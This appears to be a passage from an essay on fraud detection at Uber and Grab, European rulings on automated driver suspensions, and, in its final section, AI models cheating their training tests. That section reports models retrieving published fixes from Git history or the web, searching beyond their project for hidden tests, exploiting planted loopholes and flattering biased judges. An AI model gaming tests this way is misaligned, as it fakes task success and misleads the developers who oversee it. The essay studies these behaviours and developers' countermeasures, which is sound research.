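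A second part of RADAR looks for combinations of features that are common among the fraudulent orders and turns them into possible rules. Many of these rules are too broad. For example, if 100 of the 120 orders in an attack used a certain payment method, but so did 50,000 honest orders, blocking that method would mostly block honest orders. RADAR tests the rules on a sample of orders and then on the full data, and keeps those with high precision. An analyst reviews each remaining rule before Mastermind applies it, because even a small mistake could affect thousands of users.

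This lets Uber respond to a new fraud method before all the chargebacks arrive, but only after the fraud has caused a payment loss. It would miss trips staged for a bonus if the fare was paid in full.

*Risk Entity Watch* (Settles, Zelvenskiy and Noru, 2023) describes a system that requires neither labels nor losses. It looks for drivers, riders, payment cards and other entities that behave differently from the rest, and flags them for human review. For every type of event, it calculates the same measurements for each entity over several time periods. With 10 measurements, 6 entities and 4 periods, a single type of event produces 240 features, from which engineers choose the useful ones.

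Even among honest users, one rider can travel a thousand times as far in a year as another, so Uber adjusts each entity's figures for its behaviour over time before comparing it with others.

The system also gives reviewers a reason for each flag. It plots how common each value of a feature is and picks out the features on which the flagged account has a rare value. Suppose only 12 of 10,000 drivers make more than 60% of their trips with the same passenger. If the system flags one of the 12, it can give this as the reason, though the driver may be taking the same patient to hospital every day. Because Uber defines "rare" so that every flagged account gets at least one reason, having a reason does not make fraud more likely.

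### How connections expose collusion

A well-staged trip can look normal on its own, because a car really moved and someone paid the fare. Comparing it with other trips may reveal more. *Detecting Abuse at Scale* (Ni and Chu, 2017) explains how Uber looks for suspiciously similar routes. Uber divides the map into equal areas and lists the areas each trip crosses. If two trips each cross ten areas and share nine, they cross eleven different areas in total, so their overlap is 9/11, or 82%.

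Five million trips a day make about 12.5 trillion pairs to compare. Instead of comparing them all, Uber uses a method that is likely to put similar trips in the same group, and compares trips only within each group. This cut the running time from about 55 hours to 4, but it misses some similar pairs. Because commuters also repeat their routes, similar trips are only a reason to look more closely at a driver.

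A graph can include many kinds of connection between accounts. Each account is a point, and a link joins two accounts that share, for example, a phone, a payment card or a trip. If one account looks suspicious, the platform can then raise the suspicion scores of the accounts linked to it.

Suppose driver Ali has four passengers, Bea, Cem, Dan and Eva. Investigators have confirmed that Bea's account is fraudulent, so it has a score of 1 and the others start at 0. Bea and Cem use the same phone, and Cem and Dan use the same card. Ali has driven each of these three many times, but has driven Eva only once. Let a shared phone or card pass on 40% of a neighbour's score, repeated trips 20%, and a single trip 5%. In each round, every account except Bea's adds up what its neighbours had in the previous round, multiplied by these percentages:

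| Account | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali (driver) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Bea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cem | 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Dan has no direct link to Bea, but some of her score reaches him through Cem and Ali. If the platform reviews every account above 0.15, it will review Ali, Cem and Dan, but not Eva. Checking Dan's trips one at a time might have found nothing.

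But Bea and Cem could also be a couple who share a phone. Grab's *Graph Networks* points out that a link between two users may not be enough to tell a family from a device farm, a collection of phones that fraudsters use to run many accounts. The wider graph may show hundreds of fake accounts connected to the same devices. Grab built a database with more than a billion points partly so that its specialists can see such connections.

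Some links also mean less than others. As Grab notes in its article on graph-based fraud detection, two strangers may share an internet address just because they use the same mobile network. A relational graph convolutional network can learn from labelled examples how much each type of link should matter. Instead of a single score, it passes along a list of numbers describing each account. In each round, account *i* gets a new list

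*h*ᵢ′ = ReLU(*W*₀*h*ᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ *W*ᵣ*h*ⱼ / *c*ᵢ,ᵣ),

where *h*ᵢ is its current list, and the sums run over the types of link *r* and the neighbours *j* connected by each type. Training sets the weights *W*₀ for the account's own information and *W*ᵣ for each type of link. The number *c*ᵢ,ᵣ scales the contributions, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A final step turns the list into a probability of fraud.

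Grab trained such a network on a graph with millions of points, only a few per cent of which had labels. Grab recommends fewer than three rounds, because with more, all accounts start to look alike. The network separated honest and fraudulent passengers almost perfectly on the labelled data, but this is little evidence of how well it detects fraud that Grab had not labelled.

### Uber's test of a graph network

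Uber's test is more informative because it used later data. Molino, Yang and Hu (2021), in *Fraud Detection*, trained a relational graph network on four months of records from a small sample of users and tested it on the following six weeks. This is closer to real use than mixing old and new cases, since a platform has to judge future trips using past ones. The network gave each user one score as a driver and another as a rider, and Uber added these to the roughly 200 features in an existing risk model.

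Adding the two new scores improved precision by 15%, with a minimal increase in false positives. The scores ranked 4th and 39th in importance among the 200 features. If precision rose without a fall in false positives, the model must have caught more fraud, so the connections added useful information. But Molino and colleagues do not report the original precision. If it was 60%, the new precision could be 69% or 75%, depending on whether they meant a relative increase or percentage points.

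The labels also limit the result, because a user counted as fraudulent if there was a chargeback within a certain period. The test therefore shows that a graph helps find people who take fake trips with stolen cards, but it doesn't show whether a graph helps find drivers who stage trips for bonuses. Uber was not using the network in production when it published the article.

Little independent research fills this gap. In their December 2025 survey, Hewageegana and colleagues found no papers that directly addressed graph neural networks for fraud in ride-hailing. The three models they compare in detail were built for credit card transactions, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. They consider the model for reviews especially promising, but nobody had tested it on rides.

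They also warn that many models ignore how fraud changes over time, or handle its rarity badly. If 3% of users are fraudulent, a model that labels everyone honest is right 97% of the time. A common remedy is to weight mistakes about fraudsters more heavily in training, here about 32 times as heavily as mistakes about honest users.

### Finding dense groups quickly

A graph can also expose collusion when the platform has not identified any fraudsters. Accounts that collude tend to interact with each other unusually often, so a detector can look for the group with the highest density, which is the total weight of its links divided by its number of accounts. In the example, the five accounts have a density of 1.45/5 = 0.29. Removing Eva, who has the weakest connection, raises it to 1.40/4 = 0.35. Removing anyone else lowers it, so the method picks out Ali, Bea, Cem and Dan even if the platform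 does not know that Bea is a fraudster.

This procedure, called peeling, repeatedly removes the most weakly connected account and then selects the densest group that remained at any step. With the density measures Grab uses, that group is provably at least half as dense as the densest possible group.

*Spade* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Grab looked for customers and merchants who colluded to collect promotional payments. Grab added new transactions to a graph, used peeling to find dense groups, and passed the results to moderators, who banned or froze accounts. A search of 25 million transactions took 28 seconds. In one case, a user began to cheat one second after a search had started, and the next search caught him about a minute later, after 720 potentially fraudulent transactions had taken place. The Spade system avoids this delay by recalculating only the part of the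 graph that a new transaction affects.

On a larger graph, Spade became too slow. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Dupin*, tested three systems on two billion of Grab's transactions, including GBBS, a general toolkit for processing graphs:

| System | Average delay | Suspicious transactions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| GBBS | 6,014 seconds | 3% |
| Spade | 198 seconds | 45.3% |
| Dupin | 3.6 seconds | 94.5% |

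Dupin is faster mainly because it removes many accounts at once and divides the work among processors. Spade's precision also fell over time, from 87.9% to 68.3%, because it did not update the weights of old links as new transactions arrived. Dupin's precision stayed above 86%.

The percentages in the table are based on suspicious transactions rather than proven fraud, so they show how much speed matters but do not measure what share of all cheating Grab finds. The tests covered payments and food delivery. Collusion between drivers and passengers should look similar on a graph, but these results do not show that the systems would work as well on rides.

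Measuring density can only reveal groups. To look for other unusual behaviour, Grab trained a model, GraphBEAN, to compress its records of food and grocery orders and then reconstruct them. The model reconstructs common behaviour well and makes larger errors on rare behaviour, so Grab uses the size of the error as a suspicion score. Grab reports that GraphBEAN helped it find new types of fraud but gives no detection rate.

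### Why most flagged trips can be honest

A detector can catch nearly all fake trips and still be wrong about most of the trips it flags. Suppose 3% of trips are fake, which was Uber's estimate for China in 2015, and a detector flags 90% of fake trips and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 trips, it flags 270 of the 300 fake trips and 485 of the 9,700 honest ones. Only 270 of the 755 flagged trips, or about 36%, are fake.

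The result depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall:

| Fake trips | Recall | False positive rate | Fake trips flagged | Honest trips flagged | Share of flagged trips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 5% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 3% | 100% | 5% | 300 | 485 | 38% |
| 3% | 90% | 1% | 270 | 97 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

The last row uses the rate of fake trips that Uber hoped to get down to in China. As fraud becomes rarer, a larger share of the same detector's accusations are false.

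People often overlook this because they confuse the share of honest trips that a detector flags with the share of flagged trips that are honest. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same point about software that detects hackers, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. The same arithmetic applies to monitors that check AI models for cheating.

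Platforms can identify cheating drivers more reliably by counting each driver's flags over a week than by acting on a single flag. An honest driver who makes 100 trips can expect about 5 false flags, so a platform that acted on a single flag would eventually accuse almost everyone. A driver who fakes 20 of 100 trips can expect 18 correct flags and 4 false ones, and that total of 22 is easy to distinguish from 5. But this works only if false flags are more or less random. If the detector mistakes an honest driver's regular school run for a staged trip, it will flag that run every day.

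### Human review and requests for proof

Human reviewers can correct some false positives, but they cannot examine every flagged trip. With a million trips a day, the detector in the first row would flag 75,500 trips. At five minutes per case, Uber would need almost 800 people working eight hours a day to review them, and those people would spend nearly two thirds of their time on honest trips. This is presumably why RADAR passes only the most serious cases to analysts.

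A platform can also ask a suspect user for proof. When Uber suspects that someone is using a stolen card, it places temporary holds for two small, random amounts on the card, and the user has to look them up in the bank account and enter them in the app (Uber, 2024). A user who enters the correct amounts can book the ride, but one who fails too many times loses access.

Uber used to decline such requests and sometimes restrict the account, so wrongly flagged customers had to contact customer service. Suppose all 755 flags in the example concern possible stolen cards, and 95% of the honest customers and 10% of the fraudsters pass the check. Uber would then restrict 243 fraudsters and 24 honest customers, instead of 270 fraudsters and 485 honest customers. These pass rates are invented because Uber does not publish its own. Uber says that a group facing such checks should have less fraud than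 a control group, and that a check must not be so difficult that honest customers give up.

The check proves only that someone can see the card's bank account. A driver who stages trips with his own card would pass it, so the platform still needs people to examine the evidence in collusion cases. In Britain, Uber says that its staff review every case before deciding on fraud and that it never deactivates an account automatically. Such a review adds most when staff look at something other than the data that triggered the flag, such as the driver's explanation.

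In the system O'Brien describes, Careem sent suspicious customers to human reviewers if their past transactions made them valuable to the company. It blocked suspicious low-value customers automatically, so an honest newcomer had less protection from being blocked by mistake than a regular customer did.

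## Suspension, clawback and the wrongly accused: Uber in Europe

After flagging a driver, a platform has to decide how to treat someone who may be honest. It can refuse a bonus, delay a payment, block the account for a few days or close it for good. The Dutch data protection authority says Uber's software blocked some drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022 without anyone at the company looking at their cases. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824.99 million, and Uber has appealed.

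### Taking the money back, or not paying it yet

Clawback means taking back, or refusing to release, a reward after examining the conduct behind it. Uber's US terms of use let the company withhold or deduct promotional credits if it "determines or believes" that someone obtained them through error, fraud or a breach of the rules. Under this clause, Uber can act on its belief alone, without showing the user any evidence.

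Some penalties don't require an accusation. In China, for example, Uber had a rule against paying subsidies to drivers who cancelled too often. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps platform workers obtain their data, reported in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) that Ola, an Indian competitor that also operated in London, calculated "fraud probability scores" and used them in allocating trips and fares. A driver with a bad score could lose income without knowing that Ola suspected him.

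Clawback works badly once a driver has spent the money. The deterrence condition used so far assumed that a platform recovers everything from a cheat it catches. Now let *r* be the share of *g* that it really recovers. A driver it catches keeps (1 − *r*)*g* and suffers the penalty *F*, so cheating pays as long as the detection rate is below

(*g* − *h*)/(*rg* + *F*).

Take again the driver who makes $200 honestly, or $280 if she stages ten trips to reach a $100 bonus. A ban costs her $120 in lost work, unless she can buy a new account for $20 and carry on:

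| What the platform recovers | Detection rate needed if a ban costs $120 | Detection rate needed if a new account costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| All $280 | 20% | 27% |
| Half of it | 31% | 50% |
| Only the $100 bonus | 36% | 67% |
| Nothing | 67% | even 100% is too low |

In the last case, a driver whom the platform catches every time still ends up with $260, $60 more than she would make honestly. Suing her for $280 would cost more than it brought in, and even the large restitution orders in the American prosecutions may never be paid.

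Delayed payment solves this problem because the platform still has the money when it finishes checking. But the delay has to last until the evidence arrives, which can take two months for disputed card payments. Few drivers could wait that long for their fares. Holding back only the bonus is a reasonable compromise, since honest drivers still get their ordinary pay on time, but the table shows that it deters less.

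Identity checks help by making a new account harder to get, as they did in Massachusetts. But a strict check also makes a mistaken ban worse, because an honest driver can't come back under her own name and is less likely than a cheat to rent somebody else's account.

Unlike an Uber driver, a model can't spend its reward before the check is finished or return under another name, so an AI developer can withhold the score until a slower, more careful grader has examined the attempt. This makes training slower and more expensive, but it doesn't leave an honest worker without pay.

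### The French complaint and the first Dutch rulings

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint covered poor information, transfers of drivers' data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the investigation. It did not rule on the disconnections until 2026.

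Drivers from Britain and Portugal went to court in Amsterdam with the help of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). They relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 22, a company may not let a computer alone make a decision that seriously affects someone, such as cutting off their income. The law has exceptions, but a company that uses the main ones must still let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human review it. Uber may use software to score drivers and may dismiss them, but it may not leave the dismissal entirely to the software.

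Uber won the first ruling in March 2021. It told the court that its software only flagged suspected fraud, a specialised team then investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains.

By contrast, a judgment in a separate case, which the press reported that April, ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud, on the ground that software alone had made the decisions. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) summarises the reasoning. But Uber hadn't appeared in court. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the company said it had not known about the case and called the default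 judgment "automatic and not considered". The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Either way, the court had not tested Uber's account of its reviews, so the judgment is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

### What counts as a human decision

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did test it on 4 April 2023, when it ruled in the case of four drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber used a program called ERAF to check for fraud with dozens of rules, and two employees then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

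Three of the drivers had received messages accusing them of fraud without giving details. Uber could not show the court how its employees had influenced those three decisions, or that anyone had contacted the drivers. The employees worked in Kraków, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications they had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples of the team calling a driver after a temporary block and then deciding the case on the basis of the conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", and that Uber had broken Article 22.

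The fourth driver lost because Uber had told him what he was accused of and interviewed him before closing his account, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible. The same two-person rule applied in all four cases, so the interview seems to have mattered more than the number of reviewers. In an interview, a driver may mention something the reviewers don't know, such as a road closure that day.

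The court was judging how Uber made its decisions, so its ruling doesn't establish that the three drivers were honest. Worker Info Exchange calls them innocent, but it was helping them with their case.

The drivers also wanted an explanation. Uber argued that its fraud detection methods were trade secrets and that disclosing them could help cheats avoid detection. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised Ekker, the court found it disproportionate to withhold everything when unexplained dismissals did so much harm. Uber had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. In the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) adds that the companies could still protect their secrets by giving only partial information.

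Uber's worry has some basis. Cheats already adapt to most of its fraud rules within weeks, and a published list of factors would presumably help them. But a driver can answer an accusation about a specific detour without learning how many detours trigger a flag. Uber evidently told the fourth driver what he had done.

Six months later, Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. It had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software. In October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, which was €4,000 a day for 146 days, with more due for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the judge thought Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business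 model.

Metikoš criticises the appeal ruling for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. If a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on a fraud score, the driver may have no right to know how the score was calculated. The Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, which Metikoš hopes will prevail.

### The fine of August 2026

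The Dutch authority's investigation of the French complaint first led to fines of €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024, for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both fines. The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, concerned the blocked accounts.

The authority found that Uber had fully automated two kinds of decision. Its software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud. It did the same to drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and blocked them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

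Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's software had flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and for accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Both accusations are about intent, which the data do not record. Roadworks can make an honest route look like a detour. A driver who accepts a trip and then abandons it because his child's school calls may look just like one who never meant to come. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next".

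Uber replied that it usually suspended drivers for suspected fraud only briefly and never permanently closed their accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent bans for low ratings, which contradicts the authority's finding. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it added that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers could appeal decisions they thought were mistaken.

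Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers the software temporarily blocked for suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the authority has not published a total either. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many drivers lost work or how many of them had cheated.

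The authority based the fine on Uber's size. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the fine equals about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, and the maximum would have been 4%. Uber may end up paying less. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled in court or was still being contested, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land.

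### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described this work as still under way in August. Under the directive's Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This includes short suspensions, so Uber could no longer defend an automated block by saying it was brief. The people who oversee the software must also have the training and authority to overrule it.

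Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. The driver can speak to a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the driver's rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These duties apply even if software only supported a human decision, which closes the gap that Metikoš criticised.

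The directive also affects clawback, because it requires platforms to give written reasons when they refuse to pay for completed work. It is less clear whether a withheld bonus counts as pay for work or as an extra that the driver never earned.

The effect of these rules still depends on how seriously platforms take them. A human reviewer could confirm every flag after a glance, and courts will probably have to decide again when a review is only symbolic. A blocked driver who makes $150 a day and works five days a week would lose $1,500 while waiting two weeks for an answer. The directive doesn't protect drivers in Britain, who started the Amsterdam cases, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

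The older protection could weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then make a decision by software alone even where a human could have made it.

Drivers' groups are pushing in the opposite direction. In a collective claim set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, they argue that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay or decides who is offered a trip. The appeal court had already found in 2023 that Uber's automated pricing affects drivers considerably. A person can review a suspension, but it is hard to see how anyone could review the price of every ride. If the claim succeeded, it could also complicate remedies that rely on better pay formulas, since Uber's software applies them automatically.

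### Missed cheats and wrongful suspensions

No platform publishes how often it suspends honest drivers, and drivers' complaints are a poor substitute for that figure. Rao, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *QuaLLM*, used a language model to sort the concerns in more than a million comments on two Reddit forums for Uber and Lyft drivers, written between 2019 and 2022. The criteria for deactivation were among the five main complaints about fairness, and false complaints by passengers came up under another heading. This shows that drivers worry about losing their accounts, but not how many suspended drivers were honest, because drivers who cheated can complain too.

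Suppose a platform flags 100 drivers and 36 of them are cheating, the same proportion as among the flagged trips in the earlier base-rate calculation. A review takes two days, an honest driver earns $150 a day, and a cheat costs the platform $100 a day. If the platform blocks all 100 drivers during the review, the 64 honest ones lose a total of $19,200. If it lets them all keep working during the review, the cheats cost it $7,200.

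In this example, blocking first does less harm overall only if each cheat costs more than about $267 a day. Fraud can exceed that, as when the DoorDash group took more than $20,000 a day. But the platform bears the $7,200 loss while drivers bear the $19,200 loss, so a company that looks only at its own losses will block drivers too readily. Fines and compensation give it a reason to count drivers' losses as well.

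Often the platform could let flagged drivers keep working and hold back their pay for the two days. Cheats exposed by the review would get nothing, and honest drivers would get their money slightly late. If a driver may be using a stolen identity, the platform should instead block the account at once, because passengers could be in danger. But for a suspicious detour or a run of cancellations, holding back pay seems clearly better than a suspension.

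Mistakes also weaken deterrence. When the platform wrongly penalised 5% of honest drivers in the bonus example, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rose from 20% to 24%. Suppose the platform introduces an appeal that clears four in five wrongly accused drivers, but also one in ten of the cheats it catches. The detection rate needed falls to about 23%. If the appeal instead clears one in five of those cheats, the rate needed is 26%, so the platform would deter fewer cheats than with no appeal. Honest drivers would still be better off with the appeal, by about $13 each on average.

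An appeal therefore deters cheating only if it reliably distinguishes honest drivers from cheats. This is another reason to ask the driver for information that the software doesn't have.

Drivers' beliefs about the system also matter, because most drivers never see the error rates. They hear that Uber banned a colleague for fraud without saying what he had done. If enough such stories circulate, drivers may conclude that the software flags honest people about as often as cheats. They would then expect the same risk of a ban whether or not they cheat, so even a harsh ban wouldn't deter them, and cheating would look worthwhile whenever *g* is greater than *h*.

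## AI models that cheat their tests, and attempts to close the loopholes

Uber has to look for fake trips among real ones, because it can't control the streets its drivers work on. An AI developer builds the environment a model trains in, so it can search that environment for loopholes and close them before training starts. This removes many opportunities to cheat, but in 2026 several models found others that nobody had anticipated.

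### How the answer gets into the test

Developers usually base programming tasks with hidden tests on bugs that someone has already fixed. They reset the project's files to the state just before the fix and give the model a description of the bug. As in the leap-year example, incomplete tests can reward a wrong fix.

A model can be rewarded even for a correct repair that it copied. Most projects use Git, a program that stores past versions of the files. Resetting a project to an earlier version doesn't delete the later ones, so the published repair may still be on the disk. A model with internet access can also download it. The copied repair passes any fair test, but rewarding it trains the model to look for answers instead of repairing software. A model that can reach the tests may also tamper with them, much as the DoorDash group reset delivered orders.

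Copied answers can inflate scores considerably. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max for retrieved answers, without showing the checking model which attempts had passed. Gui cites Cursor's finding that one frontier model had retrieved the known fix in most of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the web and to later versions, the score of another model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a loss of more than a quarter of its apparent successes. Blocking the web may also have removed some legitimate help, such as documentation.

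### Looking for answers that aren't there

Gui tested whether models still try to cheat when there is nothing to find. He gave 20 tasks from the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM to eight models from five Chinese developers, and to Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model attempted each task three times. Gui had blocked the network, deleted all later versions of the code and made the files read-only, so the models could only study the code and propose a repair.

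Gui sorted attempts to cheat into three levels. At the lowest level, the model looked for later versions through Git's ordinary commands or tried to fetch the repair online. At the next, it searched Git's internal storage for deleted versions. At the highest, it left the project and searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. He did not count routine browsing of the project's history, or a model remembering the repair from its training, as attempts to cheat.

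Nearly every model tried to recover the answer at least once. Gui gives no overall rate, but his results for FFmpeg and LLVM can be counted. The table leaves out one of the ten tasks, a build problem for which an honest engineer would also search the installed packages:

| Model | Tasks with at least one attempt to cheat, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
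| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

For the eight Chinese models together, that is 35 of 72 model-task combinations, or 49%. This probably overstates cheating somewhat, because listing the computer's installed libraries counts at the highest level, and an honest engineer might do that too. Gui also says his paper does not rank the models.

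No model tried to cheat on two of the easier tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file type. On a harder task, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix had been published and tried to download it. When every way of downloading it failed, the model worked out its own fix, so sealing the environment worked on that attempt. But in training, the reward usually applies to the whole attempt, so a model that searches for a published fix, fails to find one, and then solves the problem honestly may learn to search again.

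Gui's explanation that the models learned this habit in leaky training environments is plausible, but he did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Claude's clean record is hard to generalise from, because Cursor thought it worth checking whether the same model retrieved answers in a more open environment. MIRI cites METR's finding that an earlier version, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another programming test.

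### Xiaomi's search before training

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company tried to close such loopholes before training two models. Early versions had a tendency to look up published repairs. Asked to fix a fault in a testing tool, for example, one installed a newer release of the tool and read the corrected code. Xiaomi took these steps:

1. It checked the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared each reward with its own judgement of the solution. If a wrong solution passed, the tests were probably incomplete. If a correct one failed, they were probably too strict.
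2. It cleaned the environments by deleting later versions, build logs, leftover repairs and caches. It also restricted network access and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions.
3. A "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for ways to score without doing the task. It started from known tricks and found many that Xiaomi had never seen in training and that the cleaning had missed.
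4. Xiaomi closed those loopholes and ran the hack agent again. Several rounds turned up further weaknesses, and Xiaomi stopped only when the agent could no longer exploit any environment.
5. During training, Xiaomi kept auditing the model's attempts, because a model that is still learning may discover new tricks. Attempts that a grader confirmed as cheating got no reward.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. Each training step involved about 25,000 attempts, so this could still mean up to 500 confirmed cheats per step. The 2% figure also leaves out any cheating the auditors missed, just as Uber's 3% estimate for China left out fake trips that its software didn't recognise. If Xiaomi's auditors caught half of the cheating, the true rate could have been close to 4%.

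Xiaomi does not report a training run without the cleaning and the hack agent, so it is unclear how much cheating these steps prevented. It did compare smaller runs with and without a grader that ranked passing solutions. The model trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and changed settings to suit the tests, while the one trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise repairs. This suggests that judging passing solutions more closely discourages some bad habits unrelated to leaked answers.

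Sometimes designers have to fix the proxy itself. In Xiaomi's security tasks, the model has to reproduce a known bug by making a program crash. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a reward for any crash would teach the model to find the easiest one. Xiaomi's grader accepts only crashes of the right type in the right place.

Closing the loopholes did not stop MiMo-V2.6 Flash from looking for them. After this training, it still tried to recover answers on three of the nine tasks in the table when run in Gui's sealed environments. It may have learned to do this before this stage of training, or from loopholes that the hack agent missed.

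### Loopholes planted on purpose

When a search for loopholes finds nothing, the environment may have none or the search may have missed them. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a loophole themselves and recording which models use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in 21 text-based games such as Wordle and Battleship. They gave each model a simulated set of files containing, for instance, the solution or a faulty copy of the game's code. In Tower of Hanoi, where players move disks between pegs, the faulty code allowed a larger disk to be placed on a smaller one.

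Twelve models played each game in five sessions of three rounds. On average, they used a loophole in 17.2% of sessions, but the rate depended on the kind:

| Planted loophole | Sessions in which models used it |
|---|---|
| Fault in the game's code | 34.8% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| File with the solution | 12.7% |
| File that let the player change what the opponent saw | 3.8% |

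Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But avoiding one kind of loophole did not predict avoiding another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file, yet it exploited faults in the code in 28% of sessions. Each model had only about 25 such sessions, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

In separate experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it for every model but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under that pressure. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Two of the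 five models never cheated in that experiment.

These rates are precise, but they don't measure intent. In the main test, the instructions didn't forbid the models to read other files, and opening the solution file counted as cheating even if the model was only exploring. Roth and colleagues answer that some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. That is good evidence of intent in those models, but it doesn't show how many of the other cases were deliberate.

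### A judge with a known weakness

Some tasks have no tests to pass. To train a model to give medical advice, for example, a developer may have a second model judge the answers against a list of criteria. The judge's own preferences then become loopholes, and no amount of cleaning files will remove them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences deliberately. Their reward was

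*J*(biased) = *J*(clean) + 0.5 × *b*,

where *J*(clean) is an ordinary judge's score and *b* is 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. If a mediocre answer scores 0.5 and a good one 0.8, a sentence of self-praise lifts the mediocre answer to 1.0. Because the researchers recorded both scores, they could see when the model began to chase the bonus at the expense of quality.

They trained a small model on two kinds of task, with four planted preferences for each. Six of the eight combinations produced reward hacking:

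| Task | Feature the judge favoured | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

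The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers before any hacking began. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers. Models discovered a preference sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training for quality also made the feature more common. There were only six runs, but the pattern holds within each kind of task.

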